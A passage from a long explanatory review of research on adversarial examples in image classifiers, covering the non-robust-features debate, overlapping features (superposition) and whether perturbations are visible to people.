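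A set with a high dimension also need not fill much of the space, although they suggest that it does. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once, so the sets for the ten CIFAR-10 classes can't overlap, and on average each takes up at most a tenth of the cube. A tiny ball in 3,072 dimensions has the full dimension too, but their formula puts it as far from a random point as a single point would be. Even the full-sized ellipsoid in their simulation is at a distance of about 7, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows changes with an L2 length of at most 1.74.

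To test directly whether high dimension causes the weakness or only accompanies it, researchers could train networks to have sets of lower dimension, without using adversarial training, and see whether they become harder to attack. None of the 18 networks was trained that way. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a new training method could aim for lower dimension.

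## The view that models rely on real patterns that people do not use

The geometric work leaves open why models make errors in noise that people don't. To explain this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs of cats contain faint patterns that really do distinguish them from photographs of dogs. People don't use these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, and a small perturbation can reverse the faint ones. So when a model labels an altered photograph of a cat "dog", it is often responding to real evidence for "dog" that the attacker has added.

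### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes a picture and returns a number, such as how furry the picture looks. To keep the definitions simple, they use two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and they scale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

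E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over all pictures x and their labels. The feature is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more. It helps a model classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

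For linear features, the second quantity has a simple form, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out. With an L2 budget of ε it is

usefulness − ε / σ

where σ is how much ordinary pictures typically vary in the direction that the feature measures. Take a feature with a usefulness of 0.3 and a budget of 0.5. If pictures vary by 5 in that direction, the attack lowers the usefulness only to 0.2. If they vary by 0.05, it lowers it to −9.7.

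A made-up example shows why a classifier would rely on a feature that a small change can reverse. Suppose each picture consists of just two values, x₁ and x₂. In class +1 they average 1 and 0.1, and in class −1 they average −1 and −0.1. Within each class they are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A classifier that uses either value alone is right 84% of the time. The best classifier weights each value by its average divided by its variance, which gives the score x₁ + 10x₂ and an accuracy of 92%. However, the average picture in each class lies only 0.20 from this classifier's boundary, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses x₁ alone. If an attacker can change each picture by an L2 distance of up to 0.2, the accuracy of the better classifier falls to about 50%, and that of the x₁ classifier to 79%.

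Ilyas and colleagues analyse tasks of this kind in general, with any number of values. They prove that for small budgets, and with a slightly relaxed version of the attack, adversarial training learns the correct averages but behaves as if each variance σ² were larger than it is:

σ²/2 + c + √(cσ² + σ⁴/4)

The constant c is zero when there is no attacker and grows with the budget. In the example, c = 0.1 changes the two weights from 1 and 10 to 0.84 and 0.73. A typical picture then lies 0.82 from the boundary, and accuracy drops from 92% to 86%.

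This example does not involve overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin blamed for tilted boundaries. Any classifier that ignores the second value becomes less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues therefore needed to find out whether real photographs contain values like the second one.

### A dataset without the non-robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to filter them out. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Just before its output, the network reduces each picture to a list of numbers, then chooses a class from weighted sums of them. Ilyas and colleagues treated these numbers as the features the network uses.

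For each training picture, say a cat, they picked another at random, say a ship. They altered the ship in 1,000 small steps, with no limit on the total change, until the network represented it with nearly the same numbers as the cat. The altered picture went into a new training set with the label "cat". Because they chose the starting picture at random, whatever was left of the ship couldn't help predict the label. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary test pictures. As a control, they built another training set the same way, but used an ordinary network to alter the pictures.

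| Training set and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Pictures rebuilt with the adversarially trained network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

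The main result is in the third row. The new network never saw an adversarial example, yet it kept 48% accuracy at a budget that left an ordinarily trained network with less than 5%. Only the training pictures had changed, so the weakness must depend partly on the data and not just on the training method. New networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the pictures can't simply have encoded the first network's weights. The pictures in the last row look more like their random starting pictures than like the class on their label, yet a network trained on them still reached 87.68% on ordinary photographs.

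The robustness gained this way is modest, partly because of overfitting and partly because rebuilt pictures differ from ordinary ones. With the smaller budget, the new network classified 77.33% of the rebuilt training pictures correctly under attack, 62.49% of unseen rebuilt pictures, and 48.27% of ordinary test pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack. Accuracy was 18.93% with an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, and 12.37% in one case with an L∞ budget of 4/255, which allows changes with an L2 length of up to 0.87 on these small pictures. When they trained on the rebuilt pictures with methods that don't use labels, almost no robustness remained. They conclude that changing the data alone cannot make a model robust, and their results support this.

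### Learning from mislabelled pictures

In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain real information about classes. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a new class, computed a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 that made the network predict that class, and changed the picture's label to match. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and new labels, and tested it on unaltered test pictures with the correct labels.

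In one dataset, the new class for each picture was chosen at random. In the other, it was the next class on the list, so every cat was perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer", and every deer was perturbed towards "dog" and labelled "dog". The perturbations are too small to notice, so a person would think the labels were wrong.

The network trained on random labels classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and the one trained on shifted labels 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained normally reached 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, networks trained on random and shifted labels scored 87.9% and 64.4% respectively, and one trained normally scored 96.6%. On a separately collected CIFAR-10 test set, the networks trained on random and shifted labels still scored 55% and 44%.

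The shifted version is the more surprising of the two. A person taught with those pictures would learn that the word for a cat is "deer", and would then get every test picture wrong. The network could have learned the same thing, since everything visible in the training pictures was paired with the shifted label. But it gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test pictures and the shifted label to only 16.2%. Only the perturbation in an altered cat picture had anything to do with deer. Ordinary deer photographs contain no perturbation, so whatever the network learned from it must also occur in those photographs. If perturbations only exploited accidental flaws in the first network, the new network would have learned nothing from them that applied to real deer.

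As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's answer, so these should contain little evidence for the new class. As expected, a network trained on the resulting pictures gave the correct label to only 5.8% of the test pictures and the shifted label to 65.5%. It had learned to attach the shifted label to the object visible in the picture, as a person would have.

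The random-label result needs more caution. A random label has no connection with a picture's visible content, so even a slight push to a robust feature, one that a person might use, can create a weak connection between them. Goh measured how much a classifier could learn in this way in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). A linear classifier trained on the random-label pictures, using only ten simple and provably robust features, reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet version, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. More complex robust features might account for a larger share of the total. On the shifted-label pictures, the same method gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh considers that result much more secure.

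*Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) is the original team's reply to six comments in the online journal Distill. In it, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept the point and say they built the shifted dataset partly for this reason.

### Why perturbations transfer

If the patterns are in the data, two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses a shared pattern for one network will also reverse it for the other. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues could fool one digit classifier with perturbations computed on another, although the two shared no training pictures.

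This view also fits a result from Mądry and colleagues. Their adversarially trained network withstood perturbations made using an ordinary network much better than those made using a second network trained separately in the same adversarial way. An adversarially trained network should mostly ignore the faint patterns that an ordinary network uses, so changing them should have little effect.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five network architectures. They trained each on the shifted-label pictures, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures to see how readily it learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also trained each architecture on the original data and measured how often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled it. Architectures that scored higher on the first measure were easier to fool on the second. The same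 held when they counted a perturbation as successful only if the network gave the attacker's chosen class. These results fit the explanation and could have contradicted it, although five architectures are a small sample and some may simply be better at learning anything from a ResNet-50.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all perturbations work this way. He trained a target network f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, on CIFAR-10, all with the same architecture but different random starting weights. He then looked for a perturbation that lowers

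loss(f, target class) + average over i of loss(f_i, correct class)

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong answer. The second keeps the ten other networks on the correct answer, which discourages any pattern that networks generally take as evidence for the target class.

With an L∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations made the target network give the chosen class for 98.6% of pictures, compared with 99.6% for ordinary projected gradient descent. On a newly trained network that he had not used in the search, they produced the chosen class for only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. With an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the one that Ilyas and colleagues used, the transfer rates were 1.7% for these perturbations and 82.5% for the ordinary attack.

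Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table compares his results with the original ones. The last two columns show how often the new network gave ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures the correct label and how often it gave them the shifted one.

| Perturbations in the training pictures | Budget | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, from an ordinary network | L2, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
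| Ilyas and colleagues, from an adversarially trained network | L2, 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack | L2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack | L∞, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack | L2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack | L∞, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The networks that Nakkiran trained on images with non-transferring perturbations learned to match the visible content to its wrong labels, as a person would. He concludes that the ordinary attack finds features but that "bugs are abundant as well".

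He also built a task in which errors come from overfitting alone. Each picture is all black (every value −1) or all white (every value 1), with random pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per value. He trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. Changes of 0.01 per value were then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it began to memorise the wrong labels.

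Engstrom replies that the team meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so correcting a model's accidental errors won't remove the weakness. Nakkiran's perturbations support the link between transfer and learning, since they neither transfer between models nor help a model learn. When the team added his dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

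This reply works, but it shows that the original title is too strong. An attacker who can see inside a network may use that network's accidental errors as well as the patterns it shares with other networks, so a defence has to deal with both. The table also undermines a smaller part of the reply, in which Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on shifted labels rely more on the non-robust pattern than on the visible content. Their own figures support this, but in Nakkiran's repetition with an L∞ budget the network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. Even there, it gave the correct label 23.7% of the time, far above the 5.8% in their control, so it did learn something about real classes from the perturbations. How much a network learns this way depends on the attack, the budget and possibly the network itself.

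### Features or copied behaviour

The labels in the relabelling experiment come from a trained network, so the new network may only be copying the old one. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that such copying can occur without any perturbation. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test pictures. He then used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the test pictures.

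Wallace then trained a network on handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. He sees the relabelling experiment as another case of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another from its outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct.

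The team agree that this is distillation and argue that it supports their view. The second network learns the features that the first one uses, and it can only do well on new photographs if those features are useful. It can't have copied the first network's weights, since the experiment also worked when the two had different architectures. The team also point to Nakkiran's dataset, whose labels match the first network's answers just as well, yet a network trained on it learns nothing about the real classes.

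Another of Wallace's demonstrations shows why the test on new photographs matters. He gave random labels to 32 random points on a plane, trained a small network to fit them, and trained a second network only on adversarial examples for the first. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points the labels that the first had memorised. The labels followed no pattern, so a network can pick up another's memorised labels from its errors. But memorised labels like these wouldn't help with new points, and the CIFAR-10 networks did well on photographs that neither had seen. The copying explanation therefore describes how information gets from one network to the other, and does not contradict the conclusion about useful features.

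The formal definition has more serious problems than the experiments. Goh found that blending a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a "useful, non-robust feature". If the useful half has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, an equal blend still has a correlation of 0.42, and an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the useless half. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because under it every dataset contains non-robust features.

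Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition allows such blends, but argue that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. If the features were blends, the perturbations in the shifted-label dataset would reverse only the useless half, leaving the useful half paired with the wrong label. A network trained on that dataset couldn't do well on ordinary pictures.

Goh also looked for useful, non-robust features in a real task, telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. None of the main directions in which these pictures vary was both useful and non-robust, so he had to build such a feature by adding up many weak ones. A hundred unrelated features, each with a correlation of only 0.05 with the label, add up to one with a correlation of 0.5. A network may combine weak features in the same way, which would help explain why nobody can point to a non-robust feature in a photograph and name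 it.

### Other kinds of learning

All of these experiments train networks on labelled pictures. Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should also help a network that learns in some other way. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to training pictures so that a classifier connects it with a label. The mark predicts the label but has nothing to do with the object in the picture.

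They rebuilt CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using the first experiment's method, once with a robust network and once with an ordinary one. They then trained networks on the rebuilt pictures in three ways that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same picture similarly. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got with the original pictures, so a score of 1 means that the rebuilt pictures were as good as the originals.

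With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the robust pictures scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.433. The non-robust pictures' lowest score under any method was 0.307. The gap was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the robust pictures scored 0.775 with contrastive learning and 0.861 with diffusion, while the non-robust ones scored 0.074 and 0.141. With ordinary labelled training, the non-robust pictures still scored 0.645. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work for only one kind of learning.

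These low scores may have a simpler explanation. A picture rebuilt with an ordinary network looks like its random starting picture, and only a faint pattern in it is associated with its label. Training without labels doesn't favour that pattern over the ship that fills the frame, so a network trained this way may do badly even if the pattern predicts the label well. Li and colleagues also didn't test the relabelled dataset, which is the stronger evidence for the original claim. The comparison with a backdoor doesn't hold for that dataset either, because nobody planted a pattern in the ordinary test photographs.

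Their results on transfer are harder to dismiss. Perturbations transferred well between three different architectures trained on labels, but badly between networks that had learned in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. The training objective shouldn't matter so much if the data alone determines which patterns a network learns. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for this in 2019, when they wrote that a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some models pick up. Shared training data is therefore not enough to explain transfer, and the networks must also have learned the same kind of task from it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to overlapping features inside the network.

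### What the view predicts

If a perturbation changes only patterns that people don't use, people should still see the original class. The view leaves open whether people can't perceive these patterns or merely ignore them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper that accepts the relabelling evidence, mentions limited visual acuity and difficulty with patterns spread over a whole picture as possible reasons why people don't use them. Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns incomprehensible to humans, but that may be wrong, since Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, found that perturbations averaged over many networks become recognisable to people. The patterns could still be real even if people can see them.

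Blurring a picture, compressing it or adding noise should destroy faint patterns more than strong ones. Such cleaning should therefore undo many perturbations, but it should also lower an ordinary model's accuracy on unperturbed images, because it removes useful evidence too. Ilyas and colleagues expect noise to work this way, which would also explain why errors on noisy images and adversarial examples are linked. Cleaning shouldn't help against an attacker who can find non-robust features that survive it. Its effect also depends on whether non-robust features lie in a picture's coarse or fine detail. A comment by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer in the Distill discussion showed that models can learn to classify from fine detail alone.

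Ordinary training on more data shouldn't cure the weakness, because a network that learns the data better will also learn its faint patterns better. Adversarial training should help by making those patterns useless to the network, but it should also lower clean accuracy, which fell from 95.25% to 90.83% in the first experiment. It should also need more data, because it discards part of the information in each picture. The loss of accuracy is sometimes avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues give a simple task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds it, whereas ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

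Because models learn faint patterns so readily, they should also be vulnerable during training. Nakkiran points out that the shifted-label result also works in reverse. If someone could imperceptibly alter every CIFAR-10 training picture and leave all the labels correct, the trained classifier would give the wrong, shifted label to 43.7% of ordinary test pictures.

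## The view that features overlapping inside the network are the cause

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial images mainly to the data, while other researchers have looked at how a network stores the features it learns. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's dimension. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. An attacker can add up these effects by making many slight changes at once.

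### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature, such as a floppy ear. The network compresses the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network stores each feature in the direction given by one column of W and uses the same direction to read the feature back. The bias b shifts each reading up or down, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero. The features are sparse, meaning that most are zero in any one input.

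Without the ReLU, the trained network never stores more features than it has dimensions, and it keeps only the m most important ones. With the ReLU and sparse features, it stores more. When Elhage and colleagues gave it five equally important features and two dimensions, with each feature active in 5% of inputs, the five directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighboring directions 72° apart.

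If the directions have length 1, the reading for feature 1, before the bias and the ReLU, is

x₁ + 0.309 (x₂ + x₅) − 0.809 (x₃ + x₄)

because the cosine of 72° is 0.309 and the cosine of 144° is −0.809. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The network reads 1 for that feature, 0.309 for its two neighbours and −0.809 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative bias removes the 0.309s, so nothing leaks through. This works because the features rarely coincide. Two or more of the five are active together in only 2.3% of inputs.

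An attacker can change all five at once. If every input may move by ε, the attacker raises features 1, 2 and 5 and lowers 3 and 4, and the reading for feature 1 moves by

ε (1 + 2 × 0.309 + 2 × 0.809) ≈ 3.24ε

If five features each had their own dimension, with no overlap, the perturbation would move a feature's readout by only ε. When the five features are spread evenly over two dimensions, a perturbation with an L2 budget of ε can move the readout by √(5/2)ε, or about 1.58ε. For n features spread evenly over m dimensions, it can move the readout by √(n/m)ε.

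Many slight overlaps matter much more under an L∞ budget than under an L2 budget. A thousand random directions in 512 dimensions overlap by only about 0.035 per pair on average, but the reading for one of them can move by about 36ε under an L∞ budget, compared with about 1.7ε under an L2 budget. These figures assume that the attacker changes the features directly. In a real network the attacker changes pixels, so the effect also depends on how the earlier layers turn pixels into features.

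Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They expect the weakness to persist with unlimited training data, because overlapping storage is the best solution for sparse features. The errors on Gilmer's spheres, by contrast, disappeared when a suitable network had enough data. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but removing it completely took attacks of 80% of the input's length. They hesitated to say how much of the problem in real networks comes from superposition, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

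### From toy models to ResNet18

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis make the stronger case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, which offers four lines of evidence. The first is a theoretical argument that superposition can explain six known facts, including transfer, the loss of accuracy in adversarial training, and the success of networks trained on mislabelled pictures. This is weak support by itself, because the non-robust feature view also explains these three.

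The second and third lines of evidence come from toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models on data of varying sparsity, which changes how much superposition a model develops. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped markedly where the features settled into opposite pairs, two to a dimension. To test the reverse direction, they trained models adversarially. These models had fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they compared closely, features in the robust model overlapped about half as much on average. The robust models also withstood attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

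The sparsity experiment changes the data along with the superposition, which complicates its interpretation. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should lead them to underestimate the effect of superposition, because fewer ReLUs are active on sparse inputs. The adversarially trained models provide a partial check, because their superposition changed while the data stayed the same.

The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18, a real photograph classifier. It covers only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis compared existing ImageNet versions that had been through adversarial training with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They measured superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.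 The activity of more robust versions was easier to rebuild with the same number of entries, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

They say they have no hypothesis for what else could make rebuilding easier, but a plausible explanation is that a layer's activity varies in fewer directions, because adversarial training makes a network discard information. A few dictionary entries would then rebuild that activity better, whether or not the remaining features overlap.

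Gorton and Lewis also counted the dictionary entries that attacked images activate. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the count from 126 to 351, as they would expect if attacks work through many overlapping features. The one-step attack raised it only to 128. One-step attacks usually fool ordinary networks too, so an attack can succeed without activating many extra features in the last stage.

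### Robust networks that store more

If superposition causes the weakness, adversarial training should reduce it in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it often does the opposite. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted features. If p_i is the share of a layer's total activity that goes to dictionary entry i, the number of effective features is

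F = e^(−Σ p_i log p_i)

A hundred equally active entries give F = 100. If one entry had 90% of the activity and the other 99 split the rest equally, F would be about 2.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

The effect of adversarial training depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. The number of effective features rose to as much as double on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Very small networks lost effective features on every task, while the largest gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. The deep layers no longer gained features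 when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the ResNet18 result from Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so ResNet18 may be short of capacity, and Bereska and colleagues found a reduction under those conditions. Their measure also rises when a network uses its features more evenly, whatever the angles between them, so more effective features need not mean more overlap with the ones that decide the answer. But this defense of the superposition view gives up its simplest form, in which the number of features per dimension determines how vulnerable a network is.

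### How the data fix the arrangement

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025 under another title) focuses on how the overlapping features are arranged. In its toy task, each input contains a group of numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. The network has to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the rule is known, the researchers could check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer or only the network's.

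The best attack from class j to class k, within an L2 budget, is proportional to

W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Every other class whose direction overlaps with that difference has its inputs changed too. Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. That agreement is less impressive than it looks. In a linear network the gradient is itself a weighted sum of such differences, so the match was almost guaranteed and doesn't depend on overlap.

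When Stevinson and colleagues gave a network as many dimensions as classes, it represented each class in its own direction, without compression, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. An attacker could change the network's answer only by changing the input's true class. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily.

Another experiment tested why attacks transfer between networks. Features that are often active together interfere more often, so training pushes their directions into arrangements that limit the damage. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights settled on different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs came in pairs that were active together, 33% transferred. When each class tended to be active along with its neighbours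 in a ring, there was essentially one possible arrangement, and 98% transferred. Two such networks may still differ by a rotation, but this leaves the angles between features unchanged, so the best attack is the same for both.

For real photographs, the researchers trained vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output to force the class directions to overlap. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed towards every class except the old and new ones, and compared this with how much each class direction overlapped with the move from the old class to the new one. The table gives the average correlation for each width of the narrow layer.

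| Pictures | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.5 dimensions per class | 1 dimension per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 (photographs, ten classes) | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In one example, an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also pushed it towards "ship" and away from "horse", as the overlaps predicted. This is partly because of how the scores are calculated. A class's score comes from multiplying its direction by the last layer's activity, so when that activity moves from "truck" towards "car", the other classes' scores must change according to how much their directions overlap with the move.

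The narrow layer is artificial, and the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy was only 58.7% when the layer had two dimensions, compared with 89.3% when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues therefore also trained transformers without this layer, with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that such penalties may make networks easier to attack, but Tanay and Griffin found the reverse for linear classifiers. The correlations can't settle the question because they describe the shape of successful attacks, not how many attacks succeed.

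They claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that it may matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

### The features that adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network discards its non-robust features and so has fewer to store. The toy models and the ResNet18 comparison do not explain the reduction. Elimadi used the same toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and the other 70, which stood for non-robust features, by 0.2. At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70. At the two highest sparsity levels, an ordinarily trained network dropped none.

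The result is clean partly because the set-up made any other outcome unlikely. The attacker could change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. No small feature could exceed 0.2, so the attacker could overwrite any of them several times over. Dropping the small features also added little to the network's error, because the task was to reproduce the input, and an error on a feature 30 times smaller counts 900 times less. The task also has no labels, whereas a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues has to help predict one. Elimadi, an independent researcher working alone, calls the construction an approximation and says the next step is to test the idea on real models.

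If this account is right, it weakens part of Gorton and Lewis's case. Adversarial training would reduce superposition by removing fragile features, even if overlap had never caused any errors. Their only evidence that superposition causes vulnerability would then be the experiment in which they varied superposition and measured vulnerability, which they could run only in toy models.

### What overlap adds

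A linear classifier that separates two classes has a single direction, so it has no features that can overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that such classifiers are still easy to fool. Networks with plenty of room for their classes are vulnerable too, including ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which have only ten classes. If superposition is the cause there, the overlapping features must be in earlier layers, where nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

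The pentagon calculation is another case of the linear argument, since the factor of 3.24 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights 1, 0.309, 0.309, −0.809 and −0.809. Superposition explains why the last four weights exist. Goodfellow's argument depends on the premise that ordinary pictures match a network's weights much less well than a perturbation does. Superposition supports this premise, because most of the weights behind a reading belong to unrelated features, which are rarely active together in ordinary inputs. Training leaves those weights in place because storing extra features lowers the average error, which is all that ordinary training measures.

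This view is also compatible with the one based on non-robust features. The data determine which patterns are worth learning, and the network's size and the correlations between patterns determine how they overlap. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network and hardly any others, could exploit overlaps peculiar to that network, like the toy attacks that transferred only 5% of the time. Ordinary perturbations would then exploit arrangements of features that the data produce in every network. This would also explain why a network can learn something about real deer from pictures perturbed towards "deer". In the pentagon, for example, an attacker raises the reading for feature 1 partly by raising feature 1 itself.

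Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data, since a pattern that hardly varies between pictures is easy to reverse in any network that uses it. In the view of Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others.

An experiment could test whether superposition or the faint patterns themselves make networks easy to fool, but it would have to change superposition directly in a large image classifier. Bereska and colleagues propose doing this through the architecture, for instance with an activation function that discourages overlap. Researchers would train versions with different amounts of overlap on the same photographs, without adversarial training, and compare their robust accuracy. The versions would need the same clean accuracy and, as far as anyone can check, the same features,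 because a network with less overlap might be harder to fool only because it had dropped its faint features. The tests would also have to include attacks that don't use gradients, since Elhage and colleagues found that gradient attacks worked poorly even on their toy networks when features were very sparse. If robust accuracy rose sharply as overlap fell, superposition would be a major cause in real networks, but if it hardly changed, the faint patterns would be the better explanation.

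## Whether the changes are really invisible to people

Adversarial images are usually said to fool a network and leave people unaffected. "Unaffected" could mean that people can't detect the change, that they still name the object correctly, or that the change doesn't influence them at all. In experiments, people usually name the object correctly at the perturbation sizes researchers normally use, but they can often detect the change, and even very small changes influence them a little. A person may notice odd speckles in a smooth background and still call the picture an umbrella, or notice nothing and still lean slightly towards the attacker's label when forced to choose.

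### Whether people notice the change

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, showed 35 people pairs of photographs for five seconds each and asked whether the two were identical. The researchers paired each of 80 photographs with itself, with a version altered by an ordinary many-step attack, and with a version in which the attack changed only visually busy regions. Both attacks continued until a standard classifier was 99% confident in a wrong class. Participants almost always called identical pairs identical. They noticed the ordinary attack more than half the time and the one limited to busy regions less than half the time.

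To find busy regions, Göpfert and colleagues calculated the entropy of the grey levels around each pixel:

−Σ p log p

where p is the share of nearby pixels with a given grey level. A patch of uniform grey has an entropy of zero, and a patch with many equally common grey levels has a high one. The ordinary attack left visible patterns in the uniform areas. The hidden attack avoided those areas, so it had fewer pixels to work with and had to change each of them more. An attack can therefore become harder to see while its largest change to a single value grows.

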